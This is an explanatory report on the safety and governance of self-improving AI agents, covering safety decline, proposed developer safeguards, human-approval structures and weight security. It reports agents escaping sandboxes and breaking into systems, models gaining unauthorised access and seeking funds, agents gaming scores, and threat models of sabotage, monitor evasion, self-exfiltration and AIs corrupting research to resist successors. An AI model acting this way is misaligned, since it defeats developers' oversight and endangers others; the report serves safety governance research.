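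It is harder to tell whether making or collecting tools made agents less safe, because the researchers did not measure how the agents behaved beforehand. Across eight models, agents that built a tool for one task and then faced a riskier task behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In another test, six models examined software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code, and the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of them. These poor results could reflect bad judgement that the agents already had.

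Simple fixes only partly restored the safe behaviour that the agents had lost. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%. A warning to check outside software raised the most cautious model's refusal rate for malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0%, which would still let nearly a third of them through. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

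### Why an earlier test is not enough

Shao and colleagues describe self-evolution with a short formula. At any moment, the agent is a combination of its model, memory, tools and workflow, which they write as θ = (M, mem, T, W). After each task, an update rule f produces the next version:

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the sequence of actions the agent took and rᵢ is the feedback it received. A safety test on θᵢ provides evidence about θᵢ but does not establish that θᵢ₊₁ is safe. Designers usually choose the update rule to improve task performance, and unless the feedback also covers safety, nothing in the rule preserves it.

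Repeating the safety tests after each change would probably have caught the gradual decline in the self-trained models. This is harder for agents with memory, because an agent that takes notes after every task is always changing, and running all the tests each time might cost more than the work itself. If tests are less frequent, an agent can become unsafe between them. The customer-service agent, for example, would have passed at round 50 and failed at round 60.

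Testing a component can also miss problems that arise when the agent uses it in a new context. One agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records. The tool worked as intended, but the agent then applied it to medical data, where it left in ages and postal codes that someone could use to identify patients. Shao and colleagues propose, but did not test, scanning each new tool for vulnerabilities before the agent may keep it and having a second model reassess the tool whenever the agent reuses it in a new context.

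Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on isolation and record-keeping. Their agents ran in sandboxes with strict time limits and limited network access. The archive preserved the lineage of changes, so the researchers could trace the source of a behaviour and return to an earlier version. These precautions were reasonable for an experiment with the models of the time, which Zhang and colleagues considered too limited to be very dangerous. Stronger agents may need more safeguards. In July 2026, agents got out of sandboxes that OpenAI had tested, and a record of every version is of little use if nobody notices a problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code too complex for people to understand, which would also make the record harder to use.

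They also suggest giving the system a part that it cannot modify, which could evaluate the rest and halt it. This would prevent an agent from deleting its own safety check, but the agent could still find a way to satisfy the check without behaving safely, just as some versions had raised a score without doing the task. The protection also depends on how much the designers leave fixed, and systems like Hyperagents leave less fixed than the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

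### Would an AI choose to improve itself?

The agents in these experiments changed themselves because their designers had set them up to do so. Writers on AI risk often argue that a sufficiently capable AI would improve itself even without such a setup, since greater ability is useful for almost any goal. The law professor Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. When he writes that an AI "wants" or "fears" something, he means only that a goal-directed system would act as if it did.

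Salib starts from the standard reasons to worry about advanced AI. A highly capable system can have almost any goal, it will probably find it useful to acquire resources and protect itself, and its makers do not know how to give it exactly the goals they intend. He points out that these reasons still apply when the maker is an AI. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a more capable successor with a copy of that goal. If each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the first AI has created a stronger competitor for steel.

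The first AI could try to avoid this by retraining itself, so that only one system ever exists, or by giving both systems the same reward. Salib does not think either would be safe, because an AI may learn a goal that only coincided with its reward in training. An AI rewarded for making paper clips by bending metal might come to value bending. Its improved version might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead, making more paper clips but failing by the original's standards. To prevent this, the original would have to understand its own learned goals and transfer them, which is much the same alignment problem that people have not solved.

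Whether an AI acts on this reasoning depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise the risk, improve itself, and align the improved version. Salib expects these abilities to arrive in that order, because each seems harder than the one before. Most people can understand why a misaligned AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turns out to be easier than self-improvement, AIs could improve themselves without hesitation, but people would probably be able to align them too.

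Salib's argument weakens the assumption that any capable AI would automatically try to improve itself, but it applies less well to systems that people instruct to do so. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly modified itself, but it is a weak test of his view because its weights stayed frozen and it had little reason to expect a successor with different goals. Salib also explicitly excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI and that lack awareness of their own goals, and he calls these tools a serious danger. Today's research agents fit this category only partly, because they carry out improvements that people ask for but can also reason about their situation.

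Recognising a risk may not be enough to stop an agent. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain the dangers that one AI might pose to another. However, many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task and then carried on.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also selects against agents that refuse to edit code, because it keeps only those that can still do so. A version that refused would fail its first ten tasks and leave no descendants. A frontier developer has a similar incentive to retrain or replace a model that will not help build its successor. Salib suggests that reluctant AIs might resist by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. That could slow the development of more capable systems, but it would also be a loss of control for the developer.

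## Four minimum safeguards for developers

Developers cannot treat an AI's reluctance as a safeguard if they can retrain it until it cooperates, so most proposals make people responsible for restraint. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met for two days in Beijing, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and agreed on five "red lines". The signatories included the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and two Turing Award-winning neural network researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

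The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and ...". This covers new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies. The signatories wanted developers to be responsible for showing that their systems would not cross the line, but they did not define approval. For example, a manager who signs off a month of automated experiments has probably not approved every change that results. Later proposals for human approval of each new model generation try to settle what would count as approval.

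*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same red line but addresses the more practical question of what a developer should have in place before AI agents take over much of its research. It came out of a two-day workshop that the Safe AI Forum organised for 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. The 13 authors work at Western organisations such as Redwood Research, FAR AI and the Canadian institute Mila, and Chinese ones including Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI, Fudan University and Tsinghua University. Two of the Fudan researchers had worked on the 2024 study in which open models copied themselves on request. None of the authors lists OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an affiliation, although these companies would bear much of the burden of the recommendations.

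The group agreed on two thresholds and four safeguards, two for each threshold. Developers should have the safeguards ready before they reach the threshold.

### When agents do most of the research

A laboratory reaches Threshold One when "AI agents automate most internal research and engineering". Clymer and colleagues define this as the point at which a laboratory would lose more productivity if it stopped using AI agents in its software research and development than if it dismissed half of its software engineers and researchers. This research and development includes running experiments, building infrastructure and security engineering.

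Suppose that output is proportional to staff and that agents multiply it by u. The laboratory would keep 1/u of its present output without the agents, and 1/2 with the agents but only half the staff. Giving up the agents is therefore worse when u exceeds 2, which is when the laboratory crosses the threshold.

This also partly explains the word "most". If agents take over a share f of the work and need no supervision, the same staff can finish a project in a fraction 1 − f of the time, so u = 1/(1 − f), which exceeds 2 when f is more than half.

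In a real laboratory, dismissing half the staff might reduce output by much less than half if chips are scarcer than people. For example, if output grows with the square root of staff, the remaining half would still produce about 71% as much, and the laboratory would cross the threshold at a u of only about 1.4. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. That speedup is below 2 but could be above 1.4.

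No developer is going to dismiss half its staff to test whether it has reached the threshold, so Clymer and colleagues suggest watching three indicators: how much code AI agents produce by themselves, whether they can do tasks that would take a researcher weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. The first can be high well before the threshold is reached. Claude was already writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged when the company gave its estimate of less than a doubling. The second has become less informative, since Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to the company's August risk report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The third depends on the opinions of staff, who may misjudge their own productivity.

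Clymer and colleagues did not want developers to wait for a clear signal. They recommended strengthening safeguards gradually, in step with automation.

### Understanding the safety-critical details

The first safeguard is meant to prevent sabotage. An agent with goals of its own might hide dangerous knowledge or goals in the synthetic data it generates to train the next model. It might falsify the results of a safety experiment or add bugs that delay the work. Developers also use AI models to judge other models, and an agent in that role could stay silent about what it finds.

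Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that developers "thoroughly understand" how their systems are trained and tested and why they believe them to be safe. This means inspecting training data, overseeing the code for experiments, and looking for signs of sabotage in both. They distinguish understanding from knowing the facts, since a team might know that a model trained on ten million generated conversations but be unable to explain what the model learned from them. Developers should also not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems.

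The last condition is hard to meet when agents produce more than people can read. The 19 October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company has central records of all its critical AI development activities. These records would make it much easier to reconstruct how a model was developed. But Anthropic plans to have AI analyse them for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems, so the safeguard would depend on the analysing AI being trustworthy.

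Anthropic has also tried a data inspection close to the one the workshop had in mind. It checked a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a later repeat also flagged nothing. The data may well have been clean, but a careful saboteur would also try to produce data that passes such a check. Finding nothing doesn't distinguish between these cases unless someone first plants a flaw for the reviewers to find. Anthropic has tested its safety arguments on deliberately flawed models, but less extensively than it had intended.

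OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The company acknowledges that each approach has shortcomings. This combination is reasonable, but it mostly measures how a model behaves, while the recommendation also covers whether people understand the process that made it.

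### Detecting misuse of computing power

The second safeguard concerns unauthorised deployment inside the company. Agents with access to chips for approved experiments might use them to work out how to fool the company's monitors, to contaminate training data or to find unknown security flaws. They might also take over the servers. Clymer and colleagues compare this with Stuxnet, the malware that hid its code from Iranian scientists while it ran on their equipment. If agents did something similar, the company's records of what its chips were doing could be false.

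The recommendation is that developers have robust tools to detect "egregious" misuse, whether agents are training a model, running experiments or thinking for a very long time. These could include monitoring systems, limits on the computing power for each experiment and internal security controls. The tools must work against models that deliberately try to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the models are trustworthy. Developers should also have a plan for restricting an agent's access after suspicious activity and, if necessary, shutting the agent down.

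In a basic version, the company would record who approved each job and how many chips it may use, then compare these records with readings that agents cannot edit. This is harder in large clusters, where a discrepancy of 1% might pass for ordinary waste. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would be 1,000 chips, or 720,000 chip-hours over a 30-day month.

Bookkeeping would probably have missed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself and expected them to use a lot of computing power. But the agents' purpose had changed, and this was visible in what they wrote to themselves and one another. Monitors that read this text are therefore more useful for now, but they depend on agents continuing to write down what they are doing. METR's spring test at Anthropic showed that these monitors are also not yet very robust.

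OpenAI had already used something like the recommended response plan in a separate case. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. Existing tests had not caught these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, gave users more control, and then restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the day before it announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. So OpenAI could detect and contain misbehaviour where it was monitoring, but its monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the break-in.

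OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath in August that the company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, as quoted by the newsletter thezvi. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed sandboxes for research and close monitoring of internal deployment among the company's standard measures. OpenAI probably made more visible progress on this safeguard in 2026 than on the other three, though much of that progress followed a failure.

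### When AI could become catastrophic on its own

Threshold Two is about speed. AI agents cross it if they can "rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human assistance". Clymer and colleagues spell out each part:

- Rapid improvement takes, for example, no more than a year.
- Catastrophic capabilities are enough to disrupt key government institutions or to cause destruction on the scale of tens of millions of deaths, for instance through new weapons of mass destruction.
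- Little compute means less than 100 times what developers at the frontier use for training at the time.
- Little human assistance means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills.

The time limit reflects how long governments and safety researchers need to respond. The limit on human help tests whether the AI system has the necessary expertise or still depends on a company's researchers for it. A thief who needed 200 specialists to improve a stolen model would be much less dangerous than one who needed five competent programmers.

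The computing limit is higher than the word "little" suggests. A hundred times the computing used for a frontier training run is far beyond the means of a criminal gang, and few if any companies could assemble that much quickly. An AI system could therefore cross the threshold well before an ordinary thief could make use of it. The limit also rises as frontier training runs grow, so an unchanged system could fall outside the definition one year and inside it the next.

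Clymer and colleagues describe two ways in which such rapid improvement might happen. Agents could improve the algorithms behind AI, which would make them better at finding further improvements. Or the algorithm could stay fixed while a model generates training data, learns from it, and becomes better at generating more. The researchers call both hypotheses speculative and say that AI may never cross Threshold Two if software alone doesn't yield cheap improvements. They expect Threshold Two to be the higher of the two thresholds, though they could coincide.

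Possible indicators include how fast algorithms improve, how much agents help employees in controlled trials, and how quickly performance improves on tests of dangerous capabilities. But Clymer and colleagues propose no specific metric. A developer can notice that progress has stopped, but it is much harder to tell whether a gentle upward trend will continue for another year.

### Telling governments in time

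If capabilities improved that quickly, safety measures and laws could fall behind, a danger that Clymer and colleagues call "adaptation lag". When they wrote, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before public release. Neither had a way to track the systems that companies used internally, so a government might learn of a dangerous capability months after the developer did.

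Under the third safeguard, developers would rapidly disclose to their home governments any potentially catastrophic risks that arise or grow because of AI-accelerated research. Governments could test internal models continuously and interview or survey technical staff. They might also need new legal powers to intervene quickly. Because developers would warn only their home governments, a warning to the US government would not reach the Chinese government, or vice versa. This limit is a little surprising in an agreement between Chinese and Western researchers, but it is probably realistic.

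Incidents in 2026 give some idea of how disclosure works in practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 30 July the company reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards for a test, and a misconfigured outside test environment let them reach the internet. Representative Greg Casar then asked Anthropic for more information, and a follow-up letter from his office lists questions that he said the company had failed to answer fully. He wanted to know which models and what period the company's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether it could now confirm that there had been only three incidents. He also asked how a model had tried to obtain funds and how close it had come to succeeding.

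Reports of fast-growing capabilities, the workshop's main concern, would raise the same difficulty as these reports of security incidents, because an official has to know what a company examined before concluding that it found everything. There may also be too much to report. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios article, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September. A government that received every case would struggle to find the serious ones, but if companies selected the cases, they would decide what the government sees. By that September, California and the European Union already required some reporting.

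Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. It planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such work. Embedded evaluators would come closer than after-the-fact reports to the continuous evaluation that Clymer and colleagues suggested.

### Keeping the weights from thieves and from the model

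Early disclosure is of limited use if someone has already stolen the model. Clymer and colleagues worry that after Threshold Two, a stolen or self-exfiltrated model could keep improving itself and become extremely dangerous months or years later. Their fourth safeguard is security strong enough to prevent AI systems from moving their own software out and well-resourced hackers and insiders from stealing it. They acknowledge that the spread of AI can also strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power, but recommend caution at this level of capability until it is clear that society can withstand catastrophic attacks.

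*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels according to the attackers each should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
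|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, least privilege |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
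| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because the weights are large. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte file in about 17 minutes. At one megabyte per second, the copy would take more than 11 days, which gives defenders a much better chance of noticing. Some of the experts thought this measure extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

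More generally, some of them believed that the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

RAND designed the levels with human attackers in mind. An AI agent inside a developer's network most resembles an insider, which would put it at level 3. But the agents in the July incident also found and used previously unknown flaws, and RAND treats access to large numbers of such flaws as a reason for level 4. An agent that works on the weights every day needs some access to them, so complete isolation would protect the model partly by preventing the agent from doing research.

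The techniques and know-how that improve AI systems are also worth stealing, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to them. Unlike model weights, some of these can be given away by an employee in a brief conversation. Secrecy is in some tension with the first safeguard, because limiting the details to a few people makes it harder to maintain a thorough human understanding of how a company makes its models.

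Clymer and colleagues do not name a RAND level, but "highly well-resourced cyberattacks" suggests at least level 4. The leading companies seem to be some way below that. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (recounted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, but it matters less to whether the companies fall short of level 4. In its own August risk report, Anthropic described state attackers using new chains of unknown flaws, along with sophisticated insiders, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer met that standard.

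Less sophisticated people have also gained access they should not have had. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the flaw remained open for several weeks, including about two in which it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights, but the company's own monitoring had apparently not flagged the problem.

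### A minimum without a trigger

Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". Crossing one has no automatic consequence, and the recommendations are not binding. They also do not say whether a developer that reaches a threshold without the safeguards in place should stop or continue while trying to catch up. Words such as "thoroughly", "egregiously" and "rapidly" leave further room for a company to decide that it has done enough.

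There were probably good reasons for this. Twenty people from different countries and sectors could agree on a direction more easily than on an enforceable rule, and in April 2025 they had little evidence to set precise numbers. A shared definition can also help outsiders ask better questions. But a company under competitive pressure can endorse all four safeguards and still postpone the expensive ones.

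Delay matters because the workshop estimates that most of the measures need more than two years of preparation. Work that began when its paper appeared would therefore finish after April 2027. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier laboratories and government partners, helps explain why preparation takes so long. Its first revision, in May 2026, concentrates on requirements that developers have to plan years ahead, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware. The field was still drafting the requirements for the highest security level more than a year after the workshop's paper appeared.

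Anthropic has started on some of this. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not have matching physical security. Anthropic had also begun to sign all its internal traffic to and from models cryptographically, so that tampering could be detected. By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of the improvements planned in its broader programme to harden its systems.

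Anthropic also thinks it plausible that by early 2027 its AI systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in fields including AI. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by then. If AI reaches that level so early and the security work takes until its deadline, the company could have automated researchers for several months before it finishes securing the computer systems they work on.

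## Human approval for each new model generation

If automated researchers arrive before a developer has secured its systems, a lot will depend on the people who approve the researchers' work. The 2024 red line required human approval before an AI system improves itself, but did not define approval. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, tries to do so by describing who would have to approve what, who could stop the work and who could restart it.

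Safety rules in nuclear power, aviation and finance rely on three conditions: people can understand the work, it moves at a pace they can follow, and somebody is accountable for it. AI that builds AI undermines all three. These conditions are also a good test of human approval, because approval means little if the person giving it did not understand the change, had no time to examine it, or will never be held accountable for it.

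Ginns and colleagues count a process as recursive self-improvement only if no person is involved. A company that followed their structure would need a person to approve each successor, so its process would always fall just short of that definition.

### From a research plan to a new model

Suppose a company asks its agents to make the next model better at mathematics. Before the project begins, human researchers sort the actions they expect the agents to take into risk tiers. The lowest tier might include running small experiments and analyzing the results, which the agents could do without asking anyone. The agents need a written justification and a person's approval for actions that are harder to reverse, such as changing the next model's training process or the evaluations used to judge it.

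The agents work in a sandbox and can act outside it only through a single gateway, which is ordinary software and not an AI model. The gateway allows only operations that people have approved in advance, so an agent cannot propose one action and carry out another. AI monitors from more than one provider check the work as it proceeds.

The gateway also records every action, so the record does not depend on what the agents report about themselves. The record is tamper-evident, meaning that any alteration leaves a trace, and a copy stays outside the company. One common way to build such a record is to give each entry eᵢ a short code hᵢ, calculated from the entry and the code before it:

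hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

H is a function for which it is practically impossible to find two inputs with the same result. Changing an old entry would also change every later code, so the codes would no longer match the outside copy.

After a few weeks, the agents might find that a new mix of practice problems raises scores in small experiments. They would need approval to use it in training the next model. They might also conclude that some test questions are faulty and ask to replace them. They could well be right, but a system that can change its own test can raise its score without learning anything. This is also where bounded self-refinement could become open-ended, by Chen and colleagues' distinction. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends that approval of such changes stay with an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace.

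Finally, a person has to approve the creation of the new model and its promotion, for instance to the role of research agent. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests asking at this stage whether the improvement is genuine and will last, whether the safety requirements still hold once the successor has inherited the accepted changes, and whether people can still review and correct those changes, including any to the process that generates them.

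Asking these questions before approval matters because a mistake may be hard to undo afterwards. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* warns that removing an unsafe component can leave behind the skills, workflows and successor systems that came from it. For example, if the practice problems turned out to teach something harmful, deleting them would not change a model that had already trained on them.

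### Who can stop the work and who can restart it

Any one of the monitoring systems could freeze a run without human approval, but only a human member of an external review panel could lift it. An executive trying to meet a release date therefore could not overrule the freeze.

It makes sense for stopping to be easier than restarting, because an unnecessary stop usually only causes a delay. But false alarms could become a serious burden. If a company's agents took ten million actions a day and the monitors wrongly froze a run once per million actions, the panel would have to investigate ten freezes a day. Its members would have to be on call at all hours, and they might start lifting freezes out of habit.

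An outsider with a full record of the agents' actions might have objected when OpenAI restarted its tests after the July 2026 outage. But the proposed structure would not have required the panel to approve the restart, because it requires approval only after a monitor freezes the tests, and no monitor was running on them.

### Keeping the panel independent

The second provider's monitor would report to the panel, not the developer. The panel would report to a new government body and could do so without going through the company's board. Internal and external auditors and whistleblower procedures would add checks.

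Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that directors of companies using recursive self-improvement are already exposed to liability under Delaware's duty of oversight, which courts have developed since the 1996 Caremark case. However, directors owe that duty to the company and its shareholders, who may gain from a quick release even when the public does not. This is a good reason to let the panel bypass the board.

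The outside copy of the record would also help, because a panel with its own copy could examine any day. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine. The panel's independence would still depend on who appoints and pays its members, particularly since many people with the right expertise have worked for a frontier developer or might want to.

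### Testing the structure on paper

Ginns and colleagues tested the structure against five hypothetical incidents, each modelled on something AI systems have done in experiments. The structure stopped three of the incidents before they took effect, but not the other two.

An exercise like this can expose gaps in a design, such as an action that nobody checks or a warning that never reaches anyone with the power to respond. It can also show which layer the others depend on. It cannot measure how often a real monitor would notice a problem or whether a tired reviewer would read the written case. Three out of five does not imply a 60% success rate, because the people who designed the structure chose the incidents, and nobody knows how common each kind would be.

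A small practical trial revealed faults that would not have been visible on a diagram. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that improved the written rules for their own software work, with a named person approving each change. Some of the automatic gates that decided whether to accept work failed without alerting anyone. The recurring causes were multiple items reaching a gate at once, extra spaces in the text, and unfamiliar types of line ending.

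The written record made the failures visible afterwards, which supports Ginns and colleagues' emphasis on keeping one. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* also recommends an independent tester who did not write the gates. The trial covered ordinary software projects, so it provides little evidence about how agents would behave while training a frontier model.

### Where routine development ends

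Any such structure needs a way to decide which work is routine. The Institute for Security and Technology, which had already listed warning behaviours for loss of control, began a project on this question on 11 August 2026. The project has a grant of $875,000 and the Future of Life Institute as a partner, according to *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, called for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement.

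The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* sets two conditions for recursive self-improvement. An AI system must be able to improve its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it meaningfully more capable, and it must then use the improved version to make further improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably meets both conditions, while a chatbot that helps a programmer fix one bug does not meet the second.

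Unlike the definition in the Centre's proposal, this one can apply even when people are involved. The difference could matter in law. A company might escape a rule that applied only to self-improvement "without human involvement" by having an employee sign off on changes that the employee had barely read.

The Institute for Security and Technology expects improvements to build up across models, tools and the software that coordinates agents, rather than come from a single breakthrough. It sees no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, its director for AI security research, therefore asks which configurations need stronger safeguards, as well as how to tell routine development from recursive self-improvement. The first question seems more useful, since a model that can only suggest code poses less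 risk than the same model with permission to start training runs and edit the tests.

A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu gives a more concrete example of how safeguards might rise with the configuration. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) proposes five levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary research assistance | No additional limits |
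| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes its structure | Limits on resources and permissions, compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Special licence, continuous audits |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development, highest security, joint international evaluation |

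Some developers may be approaching level 4. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that, by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

Huxiu sorts whole systems, while the Centre's proposal sorts individual actions. An advantage of sorting actions is that nobody has to agree on when recursive self-improvement began. But a long series of small, routine changes could add up to a large one. Requiring approval for each successor would catch this if the changes ended in a new model, but they may not. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved without any change to its weights, so nobody would have had to approve the improvement if "successor" means only a newly trained model. The risk tiers could cover such cases if researchers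 thought to put changes to an agent's own tools and memory in a higher tier before the project started.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

Pesce (2026), in *Delayed Neutrons*, compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. When atoms split, they release most of their neutrons immediately, but fewer than 1% emerge after a delay of up to a minute or so. This small fraction slows changes in the chain reaction enough for operators to control it. Pesce argues that delays likewise make AI development governable by giving human institutions time to act, but that these delays are eroding. Requiring human approval for each new model generation would deliberately restore one of them.

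That delay matters more as development speeds up. A two-week review adds about 8% to the time needed for a generation that takes six months, but it doubles the time for one that takes two weeks. A company would therefore have the strongest reason to shorten its reviews when its models were changing fastest.

The number of reviews could also grow quickly. Ginns and colleagues note that the amount of agent work per researcher at OpenAI rose elevenfold in five months. If a company starts with 100 written cases a week and each takes two hours to review, five full-time reviewers could manage them. If the number of cases grew in line with the agents' work, the company would need 55 reviewers. In the software trial, the human work needed for approval did not fall by itself.

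More reviewers would not help if none of them understood the changes. A written case could summarise months of experiments that no person had followed, and if the agents had drafted it, reviewers would depend on the systems they were supposed to be checking. METR's investigators had a similar problem when they needed an OpenAI model to analyse most of the transcripts from the July attack. Reviewers should probably refuse to sign anything they do not understand, but this rule would often halt research, so it would need the backing of someone who does not profit from that research. The external panel could back freezes, but the proposal is less clear about who would support an employee who refuses to approve a promising new model.

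### Outside access and competition

Companies may not want outsiders to see this much. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that their structure depends on developers being willing, or legally required, to let another provider's model check their work. That model would have access to all the non-routine actions, including changes to training, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Anthropic has already withheld similar information. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence in a recent assessment of the company, saying it might help others develop similar techniques.

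In a September 2026 open letter listed on Transluce's *Governance* page, more than 200 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations called on every frontier developer to embed independent evaluators. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited. Even if they are right, companies are unlikely to accept the most intrusive of these measures unless a law requires them to.

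A law in one country would not bind developers elsewhere. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can use its G20 presidency to promote global guardrails, but only if the United States and China take part. Until global guardrails exist, a company that followed the approval structure could lose ground to rivals that did not. Letting routine work proceed at full speed would reduce this disadvantage, though the reviews would still slow the most important changes.

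Some critics would prefer a moratorium. Ginns and colleagues reply that a moratorium would work only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction agreed to it and others could verify compliance, and they see no such agreement in sight. Their own proposal would also be hard to adopt, because it needs new laws and a new government body, but it could do some good without universal adoption. A single company that used it would be less likely to lose control of its own agents, whatever its competitors did, and its records could later help verify a wider agreement.

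## Anthropic's warning threshold and the measurement that tested it

Reviewers are most likely to fall behind when model generations follow one another quickly, so an early warning that development is speeding up would be valuable. Anthropic has defined a threshold for such a warning in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the dangers it watches for and how it plans to respond. In the autumn of 2026, it let METR examine internal data bearing on whether it had reached this threshold. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is almost exactly at the threshold.

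### How Anthropic defines the threshold

The policy describes the threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. The first is that Anthropic observes, or expects, overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the automation of AI research is plausibly the reason, rather than faster growth in computing power or some other input. Without the second condition, a company could cross the threshold by buying chips faster.

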